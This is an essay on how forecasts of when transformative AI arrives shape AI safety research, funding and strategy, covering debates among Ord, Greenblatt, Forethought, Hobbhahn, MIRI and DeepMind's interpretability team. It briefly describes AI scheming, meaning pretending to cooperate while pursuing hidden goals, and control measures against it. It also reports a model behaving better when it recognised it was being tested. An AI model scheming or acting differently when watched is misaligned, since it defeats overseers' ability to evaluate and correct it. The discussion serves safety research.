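In the last row, Priya's forecast is the same, but she gives all her money to the late case because other funders have already covered the early one. Whether the leverage argument still favours short timelines therefore depends on what everyone else is doing, which is hard to find out.

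### The case for a mixed portfolio

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the essay Greenblatt was answering, thinks the safety community may already be putting too much effort into the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. Wiblin reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He wants governments to prepare more for early AI, but suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than just preparing for one. He acknowledges that he can't see the community's whole portfolio of work.

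Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field can take even longer and still be worthwhile. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

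Greenblatt replied that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early. One reader doubted that planning for early AGI does so little harm, because companies such as Anthropic have used the possibility of early AGI to justify building more powerful AI themselves. Another disagreed with Ord's view of the portfolio. This reader said that much research on problems other than alignment (making AI reliably do what its developers intend) assumes there will be plenty of time and doesn't address how to solve those problems if there isn't.

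Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises a different objection, that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Its two authors compared worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that a future without a takeover would be 29% or 54% more valuable if automation came by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Leaving aside how likely each date is, concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in the 2027 world than in the 2035 one.

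Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If the community's resources keep growing by 10–25% a year, they will be about two to six times as large after eight more years. Forethought suggests that funders trying to prevent a takeover focus on dates nearer 2035, and that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan for even later dates. The two authors warned that they might have reached different estimates on another day. Their distinction between money and labour is still useful, because the same forecast can justify starting research now and spending money later.

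### Planning with the tools available

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what an AI company should do if it expected AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) assumes no major breakthroughs in safety research and no important new laws or treaties.

Hobbhahn set two minimum requirements. The company must keep its model from being stolen, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not succeed at scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals. If both requirements are met, the company can use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in under a year, and use the results to make the next AI safe.

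The plan gives priority to methods that researchers could improve quickly:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubles the cost of running them
- monitoring that reasoning and what the models do
- control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it is scheming
- tests that show whether these safeguards work

Hobbhahn wanted fundamental research to continue but gave it lower priority, because waiting for it to succeed was too risky if AGI was two or three years away. He also suggested that researchers might write a hundred project proposals for future AIs to carry out instead of doing all the experiments themselves.

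Hobbhahn called the plan a rough first attempt and asked for better ones, perhaps with a prize. In July 2025, a LessWrong post announced a contest for better AGI safety plans. A commenter had pointed out that Hobbhahn's assumptions excluded much of the work that might persuade the US government to step in, such as demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials or preparing for an emergency. Two people with the same timeline could therefore choose very different projects if they disagreed about how governments would respond.

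Google DeepMind also plans for the possibility of early AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it focuses on safeguards that the company could quickly add to its current training methods whenever necessary.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), plan for both short and long AI timelines. In the short term, they want to build a guardrail that estimates how much harm granting a user's request could cause, so that some protection exists if advanced AI arrives early. Over a longer period, they hope to develop a new way of training AI that offers much stronger safety guarantees.

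### Leaving theory for AI to finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that slow theoretical research can still be worthwhile if AGI is close. AIs could take over an unfinished theory, and people could direct them better if they had already worked out more of it. Decision theory, for example, could therefore be worth studying even if people working alone would need decades to get practical results.

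Nikola Jurkovic answered that this changes which theories researchers should start working on. Jurkovic argued that AI companies will decide what their AIs work on, so researchers should choose directions that the companies' leaders respect, and should postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. But John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, thought outsiders could pay to use the models themselves. Another commenter replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research.

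Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines still made such work about ten times less useful, because researchers could instead spend the time on existing models or on policy. He also suspected that theorists liked Vladimir_Nesov's argument because it let them carry on as before. Handing theory to AI works only if people can trust the AI, and making AI trustworthy is the problem researchers want it to help solve.

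### From alignment research to a pause

MIRI made a larger change. After years of theoretical alignment research, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It thought alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development.

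Timelines were only part of the reason. MIRI also considered alignment extremely hard, and had reported in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers expected AGI in a median of nine years, which might have seemed long enough to someone who considered alignment easy. After ChatGPT came out, the public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so a halt seemed less hopeless.

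Some people disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought the organization was stronger at research and should do more technical work to support regulation. A reader worried that the field was giving up on new theories too soon, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and breakthroughs such as Einstein's had looked unlikely until they happened.

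### Shorter timelines or better models

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, stopped trying to understand them completely. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now chooses problems that matter for safety and tests its methods on current models.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for the change, including that models had begun to behave in ways worth studying. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They could not have studied this problem in a model that didn't recognise tests.

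The team was also disappointed with its earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. Sparse autoencoders are meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They were good at revealing unexpected things about a model, but simpler methods often did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

Timelines also influenced the change, because the team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to favour work that would pay off by then. But it believed that frequent practical tests would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away, and that either reason alone would justify part of the new approach. The change came in a year when many forecasters were moving their AGI dates later, so a recent shortening of timelines is unlikely to explain it.

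One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have struggled if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. If the commenter is right, a preference for quick results could keep the field from making its most important discoveries, whether the preference comes from short timelines or from impatience with slow progress.

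### What funders turned down

Grant records could show how much money has moved because of short timelines, but nobody seems to have sorted AI safety grants by the AI arrival date they were planned around. Coefficient Giving's total, for example, doesn't show how much went to work that would be useful by 2028. Even a sorted list would be hard to interpret, because a grant to study current models might reflect short timelines or just interest in those models.

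The most direct evidence is still TsviBT's report of funders who dismissed human intelligence enhancement because timelines were short. TsviBT thinks that if alignment is too hard for people today but enhanced people could solve it, producing them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI worry that AGI could be close, but they also favour enhancement because they want governments to halt AI development, which would allow time for it. A funder who thinks a halt is impossible has much less reason to fund enhancement.

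*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* adds that the shortage of money for slow projects can sustain itself. People don't develop such projects because they don't expect funding, so funders see few good proposals and feel no need to change. Much of this effect wouldn't show up in grant records, because the missing projects were never proposed.
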